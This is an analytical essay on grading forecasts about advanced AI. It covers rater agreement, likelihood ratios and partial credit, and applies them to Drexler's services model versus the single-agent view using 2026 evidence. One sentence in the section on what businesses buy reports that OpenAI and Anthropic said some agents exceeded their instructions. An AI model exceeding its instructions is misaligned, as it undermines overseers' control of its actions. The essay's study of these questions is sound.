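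For each claim, the grader should write down one or two ways events could have gone and the mark the claim would have earned in each. If these outcomes are very different and the claim passes in all of them, it is probably too vague to grade.

The grades "too vague" and "not yet due" need their own rules, because otherwise a grader can use them to discard inconvenient results. A claim is too vague if two people separately write criteria that lead to different grades, and nothing else in the text shows which criteria are right. This category need not be large. When nine volunteers graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, 58 of their 531 ratings (11%) were "cannot decide".

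"Not yet due" will probably be a more common verdict in disputes about advanced AI. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thought it would be reasonable to postpone judgement on most of the questions in that debate. Each postponed claim should have a review date and a note of what would settle it. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) goes further and lists the evidence that would reverse each of its verdicts.

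Graders should also report how much the excluded claims could change the final score. If 15 of 40 claims are right, 15 are wrong and 10 are too vague to grade, the score is 50% of the 30 graded claims. Counting all the vague claims as wrong would make it 38%, and counting them all as right would make it 63%.

### Measuring agreement

At least two people should grade each claim separately and report how far they agreed. The share of identical marks is not enough, because graders who mark nearly everything "right" will often agree by luck. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

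α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the disagreement between the graders, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement we would expect if we shuffled all the marks at random. Alpha is 1 if the graders always agree and about 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. It works for any number of graders, even if some of them skip claims.

Suppose two graders mark ten claims as right or wrong. Both mark six claims "right" and two "wrong", and they disagree about the other two, so *D*ₒ is 0.2. Of their 20 marks, 14 are "right" and 6 are "wrong". The chance that two marks drawn at random differ is 2 × 14 × 6/(20 × 19), or 0.44. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.44, or about 0.55.

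Now suppose both say "right" for eight claims and disagree about the other two. They still agree 80% of the time, but 18 of the 20 marks are now "right", so *D*ₑ is only 0.19 and alpha is about −0.06, which means their agreement is no better than chance. Krippendorff advised relying on results only if alpha is at least 0.8, and drawing only tentative conclusions if it is between about 0.67 and 0.8.

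*Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) gives enough figures for a rough estimate of alpha among its 34 graders. If we measure disagreement on the five-point scale by the squared distance between marks, alpha is about one minus the ratio of the average variance within a statement to the variance of all the marks together. The overall percentages, from 12% true to 52% false, give a total variance of about 2.1. The standard deviation within a statement averaged 0.97, so the average variance within a statement was at least 0.97², or 0.94. Alpha was therefore at most about 0.56. The graders agreed much more than they would have by chance, but not enough for anyone to rely on a single volunteer's marks, and the average of all 34 is more dependable.

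Early attempts to use AI models as graders also need this check. Spicer compared a model's marks with Arb's on ten of Asimov's predictions, and they matched on seven. Alpha was 0.57 if the three possible marks were about equally common, but only 0.16 if 16 of the two graders' 20 marks were "right".

When the model and the human graded Kokotajlo's essay, their marks differed by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. Two graders choosing marks at random would differ by 0.89 on average. The model was from early 2025 and had no web search. The models of late 2026 are much more capable, so they may do far better, but a grader who uses one should still publish how closely its marks match those of human graders.

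When graders disagree, they should record whether they disagree about the facts or about what the claim means. Further research can settle a disagreement about the facts, but a disagreement about meaning should go back to the people who wrote the criteria.

### Comparing two views

To compare two views, the grader estimates how likely each observation was under each view and under a baseline. Simply counting correct predictions could favor the side that made safer claims.

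The baseline should come from documents of the time, such as surveys, rival forecasts and trends that people had already plotted. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* had read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in high school when it came out, and remembered marking in the margins whether each prediction seemed right. Those notes may be an unusually good source, because they would show how the predictions looked to a reader who could not know the outcome. They would not be a complete baseline, because, as another commenter pointed out, it is easier to agree with an idea than to come up with it.

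Because independent likelihood ratios multiply, their logarithms add. With logarithms to base 2, each point represents a doubling of the odds:

log₂(odds after) = log₂(odds before) + log₂(*LR*₁) + log₂(*LR*₂) + …

Suppose four observations favour the first view over the second by ratios of 4, 2, 1 and ½. The base-2 logarithms of these ratios are 2, 1, 0 and −1. They add up to 2, so together the observations favour the first view by four to one. The first observation matters most, because without it the total is 0 and neither view is ahead.

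A vague claim adds almost nothing to this sum. A claim with one clear meaning might have a 50% chance of coming true if the first view is right and a 25% chance if the second is. If it comes true, the ratio is 2. If the claim instead has three independent readings, each with those same chances, and the grader accepts any of them, the chance of success is 88% (1 − 0.5³) under the first view and 58% (1 − 0.75³) under the second, so the ratio falls to 1.5. With ten readings, the chances are 99.9% and 94%, and the ratio of 1.06 adds only 0.08 points.

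Some claims sound bold but rule out almost nothing. Armstrong and colleagues discuss Bruce Edmonds's argument that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. This allows for a machine that outperforms every human in any situation a human would ever encounter, though the argument seems at first to make AI impossible. Almost any future fits the argument, so its ratio is close to 1.

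Adding logarithms also exaggerates the evidence if the observations are not independent. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* imagined someone making 1,000 predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes. Nearly all of those predictions would succeed or fail together.

For a smaller example, suppose rapid growth in computing power has an 80% chance under the first view and a 40% chance under the second. Seven predictions each have a 90% chance of coming true if the growth happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't, and nothing else connects them. Each prediction then has a 74% chance under the first view and a 42% chance under the second, a ratio of 1.762. If all seven come true, a grader who treats them as independent gets 1.762⁷, or about 53 to one in favor of the first view. The correct ratio is two to one, because the seven successes are evidence only that computing power grew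 rapidly, which is twice as likely under the first view.

The grader should group claims that share a cause and give each group one ratio, much as the AI Futures Project averaged its results by category.

### Partial credit and closeness to the truth

Philosophers use "truthlikeness" to mean how close a false theory is to the truth. Karl Popper proposed a definition in 1963 that compared the true and false consequences of two theories. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, by this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another. A natural alternative is to count how many features of the world a theory gets right, as graders do when they give partial credit. Miller showed that this count can depend on the words we use to describe those features.

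Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster predicted cold, rainy and windy weather, and made one mistake. Another predicted cold, dry and still weather, and made three. Call weather "Minnesotan" if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is hot and windy or cold and still. In these terms, the weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, so the first forecast was wrong about all three features and the second was wrong only about the heat.

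People arguing about AI can influence a forecast's grade by choosing which features to list. A grader who counts "same model", "same training" and "same values" as three features gives the single-agent view three chances to earn credit. Listing translation, coding and medical advice as three separate services does the same for the other side. To prevent this, the grader should take the list of features from the forecaster's own words, and supporters of both sides should approve it before anyone assigns credit. This doesn't solve the philosophers' problem that the grade depends on the vocabulary, but it keeps people from choosing the vocabulary after seeing the result.

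### Checking and publishing the verdict

The grader should then recalculate the result under other reasonable rules, such as giving partial successes no credit, half credit or full credit, weighting claims singly or by group, and using each side's likelihood estimates. If the same view wins under every rule, the verdict doesn't depend on the grader's preferences. If not, the grader should publish the range of results and say which choice changes the winner. Tetlock's comparison of foxes and hedgehogs passed this test, while the grade for *AI 2027* depended on the method of averaging.

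Publishing every claim lets other people repeat these checks. Arb's spreadsheet is a good model. It has columns for each prediction's exact words, source file, year written, target year and difficulty, plus notes on the grade.

One reader noticed that the summary table in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* gave 8 ambiguous predictions and 6 wrong ones, though the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7. The same reader then put the total at 37, when it is 35. Anyone can correct both errors because the yearly figures are public, but overall verdicts are much harder to check. Collier introduced her interview with Kokotajlo by calling his predictions "frighteningly accurate", but the interview covers several clear misses.

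### Objections to the procedure

Graders know the outcome, so even careful ones will overestimate how predictable it was. This bias distorts a likelihood ratio less if it affects both views equally. Suppose the outcome had a fair likelihood of 30% under one view and 10% under the other, a ratio of 3. If hindsight moves both halfway to certainty, they become 65% and 55%, and the ratio falls to about 1.2. The evidence then looks weaker than it is, but it still favours the same view. If hindsight affects only the first likelihood, the ratio rises to 6.5. Supporters of each view should therefore estimate both likelihoods, so that a one-sided error is easier to see.

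An AI model might also help write the criteria, because its training data ends on a certain date. The model that graded Kokotajlo's essay had data up to October 2023, so it could have written criteria for his 2024 predictions without information about what happened. Such models have their own faults, and this one graded a prediction about 2030. For a text from 2019, someone would have to train a capable model only on older writing.

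Another objection is that likelihoods assigned afterwards are guesses. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Hanson made a related point in his debate with Yudkowsky. He argued that people can't distinguish a theory that truly explains past data from one fitted to it afterwards, so they should rely on tools that have already made successful predictions.

No calculation can turn a guess into a measurement, but the grader can show how much the result depends on the guesses. Suppose supporters of the first view say the observation had a 60% chance if the first view was right and a 20% chance if the second was, while supporters of the second view say 50% and 40%. The observation then favours the first view by between 1.25 and 3 to one. If the original texts give no basis for an estimate, the ratio should be 1, which favours neither view. It is better still for both sides to write down likelihoods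 for future events now, as Tetlock's experts did.

A framework can also be useful without forecasting anything. Armstrong and colleagues thought Omohundro's claims about AI drives were much better as a warning than as a statement of what must happen, and were a good simplified model for other predictions. A grader can record this usefulness separately from accuracy. But hindsight can make a text seem more useful than it was. The volunteers who graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were told to ask whether a prediction would have been useful to someone planning in 1999, rather than impressive to someone looking back. Defenders of a framework should likewise be able to name a decision it improved.

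Forecasts can also change what people build. *Is specific technological progress predictable?*, a set of university lecture notes, describes forecasts as stories meant to persuade people to act, and notes that they can be self-fulfilling. If companies built AI services because they had read Drexler, his forecast would still have come true, but it would be weaker evidence that he understood AI well.

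A forecast can help cause the event it predicts, which makes the event weaker evidence for one view over another. Suppose an event has a 60% chance under the first view and a 20% chance under the second, a ratio of 3. If there is also a 50% chance that readers of the forecast will make the event happen whichever view is right, the chances rise to 80% and 60%, and the ratio falls to 1.33. A warning can instead lead people to prevent the event it predicts. Anyone who excuses a failed forecast on these grounds should provide evidence from the time, such as a company's plans before and after its staff read the warning.

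## The procedure applied to AI services and the single agent

Ten claims, five from each side, are enough to try the procedure on the dispute over AI services. The services claims all come from Drexler's 2019 report. The single-agent claims come from Yudkowsky's posts in the 2008 debate, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Gwern's 2016 essay on tools and agents. Drexler wrote three to eleven years after these texts appeared, so he had seen much more of deep learning.

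The procedure's safeguards work only partly here, because nobody can now write criteria for these claims without knowing what happened, and no supporter of either view has approved the paraphrases in the table. The grades and likelihoods below are judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate the totals.

| Claim | Author | What counts as a hit in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
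| Different kinds of service will run on substantially distinct systems | Drexler | Separately built models lead in most kinds of service |
| Broadly capable systems will coordinate narrower ones | Drexler | Leading products divide large jobs among components, and the components are narrower than the whole |
| Companies can release AI systems as fixed versions | Drexler | The main commercial models do not change while customers use them |
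| Economic competition does not in itself call for open-ended, self-directed agents | Drexler | Businesses buy AI for tasks they set, and show little demand for agents that find their own work |
| Superintelligent services will exist before self-modifying agents of that level | Drexler | The services arrive first |
| Agents will be worth more than tools, and businesses whose AI waits for approval will lose to those whose AI acts | Gwern | Businesses adopt agents on a large scale, and those that drop human approval do better |
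| Systems that learn to choose their actions will be more intelligent | Gwern | Leading models owe much of their ability to training of this kind |
| An AI that matches people at a demanding research job will be able to learn many other jobs | Yudkowsky | General models lead in most kinds of demanding work |
| AI projects will keep incompatible designs, so improvements will stay with the project that made them | Yudkowsky | Rivals need more than a year to match a leader's advance |
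| A very fast rise to superintelligence will let one project dominate the world | Bostrom | The fast rise happens, and one project dominates |

A claim with two parts earns half credit if one part is true and the other is false or unproven.

### General models and specialised ones

Drexler wrote that generality was "a challenge, not a default", and that developers should expect diminishing returns from extending one system across the whole range of human knowledge.

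In 2026, however, the leading developers mainly sell general models that differ more in size than in purpose. OpenAI's range runs from Luna, the smallest, through Terra and Sol to Astra. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Ted Sanders, who said that size alone accounts for much of the variation in performance. Sanders also mentioned some differences in skill. He thought Terra was probably better than the larger models at technical communication and a bit worse at most other things.

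The same general models do several of the jobs that Drexler listed as examples of distinct services, including translation, theorem proving, computer hacking and computer security. In August 2026, a security company used two general models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol, along with its own tool, to find a serious flaw in the programming language PHP.

Robots are a harder test of generality, because companies had already built dedicated models to control them. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that language models mostly failed at controlling a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks by supervising a pretrained controller. In September an OpenAI employee had GPT-6 Astra paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. Williams (2026) described the result in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* and asked whether general language models would control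 the robots of the future.

By late November, general language models held the first two places in at least one ranking for robot control, ahead of every dedicated design, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). They were still slow and expensive. In one test with real robots, the best language model completed one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost $115.

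Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at household and industrial tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, but they got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, and none got any laundry into a washing machine. The test compared language models only with each other, so it doesn't show how a dedicated robot model would have done.

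Dedicated models are also still in use. Google DeepMind offers separate models for video, music and interactive worlds. On 10 November, Parada (2026) announced a new one for robots in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid robot used it to sort metal brackets on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, with 96% success. Google did not say how many attempts this covered or how long they took.

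Drexler's claim about distinct systems is a miss, because general models now do most kinds of work that people buy from AI companies. The best argument for half credit is that video, music and factory robots still have their own models. Playground also suggests that developers may be training their general models specifically for robots. It rates GPT-6.2 Astra 382 points higher at robot control than the model's coding scores would predict, which makes the model's odds of beating a rival about nine times as high.

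A defender of Drexler could also cite the small networks inside some language models, though these are not distinct systems in his sense, because they are parts of one model that developers train and sell as a whole. Drexler described a translation system in which a managing component passed sentence fragments to a few of its thousands of small networks, which had specialised during training. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same technique, called mixture of experts, as an important way to enlarge language models.

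Yudkowsky's claim about general minds is a hit. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it first on tests of command-line computing, business workflows and reasoning over professional documents. But the success of general models doesn't prove that a narrow system could never match a human researcher, and Yudkowsky's own example was biology, which none of these tests covers.

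### Teams of agents

Leading products divide large jobs among several components. Willison tried a mode of Anthropic's Claude Code in which the model writes a program that sets up and coordinates subagents. He gave it a one-sentence request for a database extension, and the system worked on it for more than 12 hours. The Mercedes-Benz robot used two models, one to keep track of the job and one to move its arms and hands.

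Developers also have AI systems check each other. Drexler had recommended this as a safeguard and thought it would be natural to build independent systems to criticise one another's proposals. Willison often has Claude and GPT models look for flaws in each other's work, and Anthropic also uses such reviews extensively.

Drexler's claim about coordination gets half credit because Claude Code's subagents are general models with narrow assignments, not narrow systems. The strongest argument for full credit is that Drexler told readers to focus on services rather than on how developers implement them, and a general model that only checks code for errors provides a narrow service.

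### What businesses buy

Businesses have adopted agents quickly, at least for programming. Willison cites figures from the code-hosting site GitHub, where the number of code changes merged each month tripled in less than a year, to 220 million. He attributes this to coding agents. Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day into its own code in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. Its quarterly revenue rose from about $4.8 billion at the start of the year to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, though this includes revenue from customers who only want answers to questions.

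There is much less evidence that businesses do better when they stop requiring human approval. The most extreme example Willison gives is Spawn, an online game whose players can change its world by asking an AI. Its developers let agents alter the live game every hour, and spend 30 times as much on AI as on salaries. Willison thought this was working surprisingly well for a game, but had trouble imagining it for software where mistakes matter more. Anthropic's Claude Code team still has people look at changes, usually after Claude has reviewed and corrected them.

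Gwern's claim about the value of agents therefore gets half credit. Gwern's reason was that businesses whose AI waits for people would lose, and one game company's account of itself cannot establish that. A supporter could still argue that the main point was the comparison between agents and tools, and that the market has settled it in favor of agents.

Drexler granted that scientific curiosity would encourage people to build open-ended, self-directed agents, but argued that stronger forces, such as economic and military competition, "do not in themselves call for such agents". Most customers still set the task, as Willison did with his database extension. But about 60% of the work at Spawn starts from an error, a bug report, a feature request or an oddity in the logs, and agents decide which reported bugs are worth fixing. Zhang and colleagues describe a wider move from chatbots towards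 "digital colleagues", which keep their files and reusable procedures from one task to the next.

This claim also gets half credit. Businesses mostly buy AI for tasks they set, but some now pay for agents that find their own work. The claim would be a hit if "self-directed" meant choosing one's own goals, since Spawn's agents still serve the company's goals. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that some of their agents had exceeded their instructions, but that doesn't show customers want agents with their own goals.

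Gwern's other claim, that learning to choose actions makes a system more intelligent, is a hit. Early chatbots produced an answer in one pass. Zhang and colleagues describe how developers then used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length, and built agents that use tools and check their work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model chose which strategy notes to keep and built its own tools while playing unfamiliar games.

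The best argument for half credit is that models still get most of their knowledge from predicting text, which doesn't involve choosing actions. Customers also make some of the choices that Gwern expected the AI to make. For example, they can set how much reasoning GPT-6 Astra does, and Artificial Analysis found that the average cost of a task rose from $0.82 at the lowest setting to $3.26 at the highest.

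### Learning during use

The main commercial models do not learn on the job the way a person does. Zhang and colleagues describe the knowledge in a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, as "static after training", so anything the model learns later has to be stored elsewhere. In the humanoid test, each model practised a task five times and then faced ten new scenes. It could carry over only the notes and code it had written.

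Drexler's claim about fixed versions is a hit, but an easy one, because companies already released fixed models in 2019 and Drexler called this standard practice. The best argument for giving it only half credit is that the notes an agent keeps can greatly change its behaviour. Drexler valued fixed versions because they are more predictable, and an agent that has written itself a hundred pages of instructions may not be predictable. However, notes are easier to control than weights that keep changing, because people can read or delete them.

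### Whether one project is ahead

No developer had a large lead in the autumn of 2026. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place in both of Artificial Analysis's main rankings, with 53 points for general ability and 62 for coding. On 23 October Willison reported general scores of 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 53 each for Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Four developers were therefore within five points of each other. Moonshot had also promised to let anyone download its model.

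These model families are not fully independent, because some developers train their models on the output of other developers' models. Anthropic told investors that this practice, called distillation, had accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue before the company cut it back. If the share had been 5% in the second quarter, when revenue was $11.5 billion, rivals would have spent about $575 million in three months on copying the abilities of Anthropic's models.

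Distillation also lets improvements spread, which counts against Yudkowsky's expectation that they would stay with the project that made them. That claim is a miss, though his defenders could argue for "not yet due" because he was writing about an AI that rewrites its own code, and nobody has built one that does so without human involvement. They could add that public rankings leave out companies' unreleased models.

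Drexler gets no credit for the close competition, because his model did not predict it.

### Claims about superintelligence

Neither claim about superintelligence is due yet. Drexler predicted whether superintelligent services or self-modifying agents would come first, and nobody has built either. Bostrom's claim depends on AI rising from roughly human ability to far beyond it within hours, days or weeks, which has not happened either.

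Drexler's forecast that senior people would keep strategic decisions for themselves can't be graded yet, for a similar reason. He argued that an AI able to make excellent decisions could instead offer its users excellent options, and that people could still choose quickly from a short list. The forecast can be properly tested once AI gives better strategic advice than people do, and leaders have to decide whether choosing for themselves is worth the risk of choosing worse.

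### Swapping the authors' names

Imagining that each claim came from the other side changed two of the grades.

Drexler's claim about AI research is part of his claim about superintelligence, which is "not yet due." He and Yudkowsky were both describing what would happen as AI took over nearly all of the research, and people still steer much of it. AI research increasingly uses AI, and progress still comes from many systems and people, as Drexler expected. This doesn't earn him a hit, because his alternative to Yudkowsky's self-improving AI can't be due before Yudkowsky's prediction is.

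Gwern's claim that agents would be worth more than tools also looked correct at first, because businesses have adopted so many agents. But Drexler lost half a point when his components turned out not to be narrow, and Gwern should be graded just as strictly. If Drexler had predicted that businesses would lose by waiting for human approval, his critics would surely have asked for evidence, so Gwern's claim needs that evidence too.

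Two of the hits also depend on generous readings of the word "can". Drexler wrote that released versions can be fixed, and Gwern argued that an agent can choose how long to think. Luu refused to grade statements that something "may" happen, and a grader who applied that rule here would have to drop both predictions.

Yudkowsky's claim about general minds is read more broadly here than his example of biology strictly supports. Without the broader reading, it would have no grade. Drexler's claim about distinct systems is also read more broadly, but this doesn't help him because the claim is wrong on either reading.

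### Adding up the grades

The last column below gives the most defensible alternative to each grade.

| Side | Claim | Grade | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | Distinct systems for different services | Miss | Half |
| Services | Broad systems coordinate narrower ones | Half | Hit |
| Services | Released versions are fixed | Hit | Half |
| Services | Competition does not call for open-ended agents | Half | Hit |
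| Services | Superintelligent services come before self-modifying agents | Not yet due | None |
| Single agent | Agents beat tools that wait for approval | Half | Hit |
| Single agent | Choosing actions makes a system more intelligent | Hit | Half |
| Single agent | An AI fit for one research job can learn many others | Hit | Half |
| Single agent | Improvements stay with the project that made them | Miss | Not yet due |
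| Single agent | A fast rise lets one project dominate | Not yet due | None |

Each side has four claims that are due. Counting only full hits, the single-agent side scores 2 out of 4 (50%) and the services side 1 out of 4 (25%). With half credit for partial hits, the scores are 2.5 (63%) and 2 (50%).

This lead is fragile. If every claim received its alternative grade, the services side would lead by 50% to 33% on full hits and by 75% to 67% with half credit. The lead also depends on counting the success of general models twice, as a hit for Yudkowsky and a miss for Drexler. Without those two claims, each side would have one full hit out of three, and the services side would lead by 2 points to 1.5 with half credit.

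Likelihood ratios avoid this double counting. The next table combines claims that depend on the same facts and gives estimates of how probable each observation was under each view. A ratio above 1 favours the single-agent view, and a ratio below 1 favours services.

| Observation | Chance under the single-agent view | Chance under the services view | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General models do most kinds of work | 60–80% | 20–40% | 1.5–4 |
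| Agents sell widely, mostly for tasks that customers set | 40–60% | 30–50% | 0.8–2 |
| Developers train models to choose actions | 80–90% | 60–80% | 1–1.5 |
| Products divide large jobs among components | 40–80% | 80% | 0.5–1 |
| Released models have fixed weights | 60–90% | 90% | 0.67–1 |
| Several developers stay close together | 35–70% | 70% | 0.5–1 |

The success of general models has the highest ratio because Drexler gave explicit reasons to expect something else. Training models to choose actions counted as a full hit for Gwern, but it hardly separates the two views because Drexler also expected developers to use reinforcement learning. Drexler took no position on competition between companies, so the 70% in the last row is a guess at what an informed outsider would have said.

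Multiplying the lowest ratios gives 0.2, or five to one for services. Multiplying the highest gives 12 to one for the single agent. The midpoint of this range on a logarithmic scale is about 1.5 to one for the single agent. Someone who began with even odds would end up about 60% confident in the single-agent view. Even that may be too high, because the observations are not fully independent. General models, for instance, are part of the reason agents sell so well.

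The single-agent side is therefore slightly ahead by all three methods, but the range of likelihood ratios is wide enough that either side could win. Two narrower conclusions are more certain. Drexler was wrong to expect distinct systems for different services, and Yudkowsky was wrong to expect improvements to stay with one project. Both claims are misses. Every ratio in the range for distinct systems counts against Drexler's view, and no ratio for the closeness of developers favours the single-agent view.

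### What counts as unified

The overall result also depends on what "unified" means. If systems that share weights count as one system, a team of subagents on the same model is not a group of narrower systems, and Drexler loses his half credit for coordination. The ratio for dividing jobs among components rises to between 1 and 2, because a single-agent theorist could well have expected one model to act through many copies of itself.

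If "unified" instead means acting together towards a common goal, two copies of a model that work for different customers are two systems. Subagents work together on a customer's task, but each has its own narrow assignment, and there is no sign that copies serving different customers share a larger aim. Under this definition, Drexler's claim about coordination becomes a hit, and his claim about distinct systems rises to half credit because the systems run separately, even though developers built them from one model. The success of general models also becomes weaker evidence for a single agent, with a ratio of 1 to 1.5.

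| Meaning of "unified" | Full hits, services to single agent | With half credit | Middle likelihood ratio | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As graded above | 1 to 2 | 2 to 2.5 | 1.5 to one for the single agent | 5 to one for services, to 12 to one for the single agent |
| Shared weights | 1 to 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 3 to one for the single agent | 2.5 to one for services, to 24 to one for the single agent |
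| Joint action | 2 to 2 | 3 to 2.5 | 1.3 to one for services | 7.5 to one for services, to 4.5 to one for the single agent |

If "unified" means shared weights, the single-agent side wins by all three methods. If it means joint action, the two sides tie on full hits and the other two methods favour services. Both conclusions are based on the same facts about the AI systems of 2026. The choice of definition also changes the narrower finding about distinct systems, because Drexler was half right if "unified" means joint action. It doesn't change the narrower finding about competition between developers.
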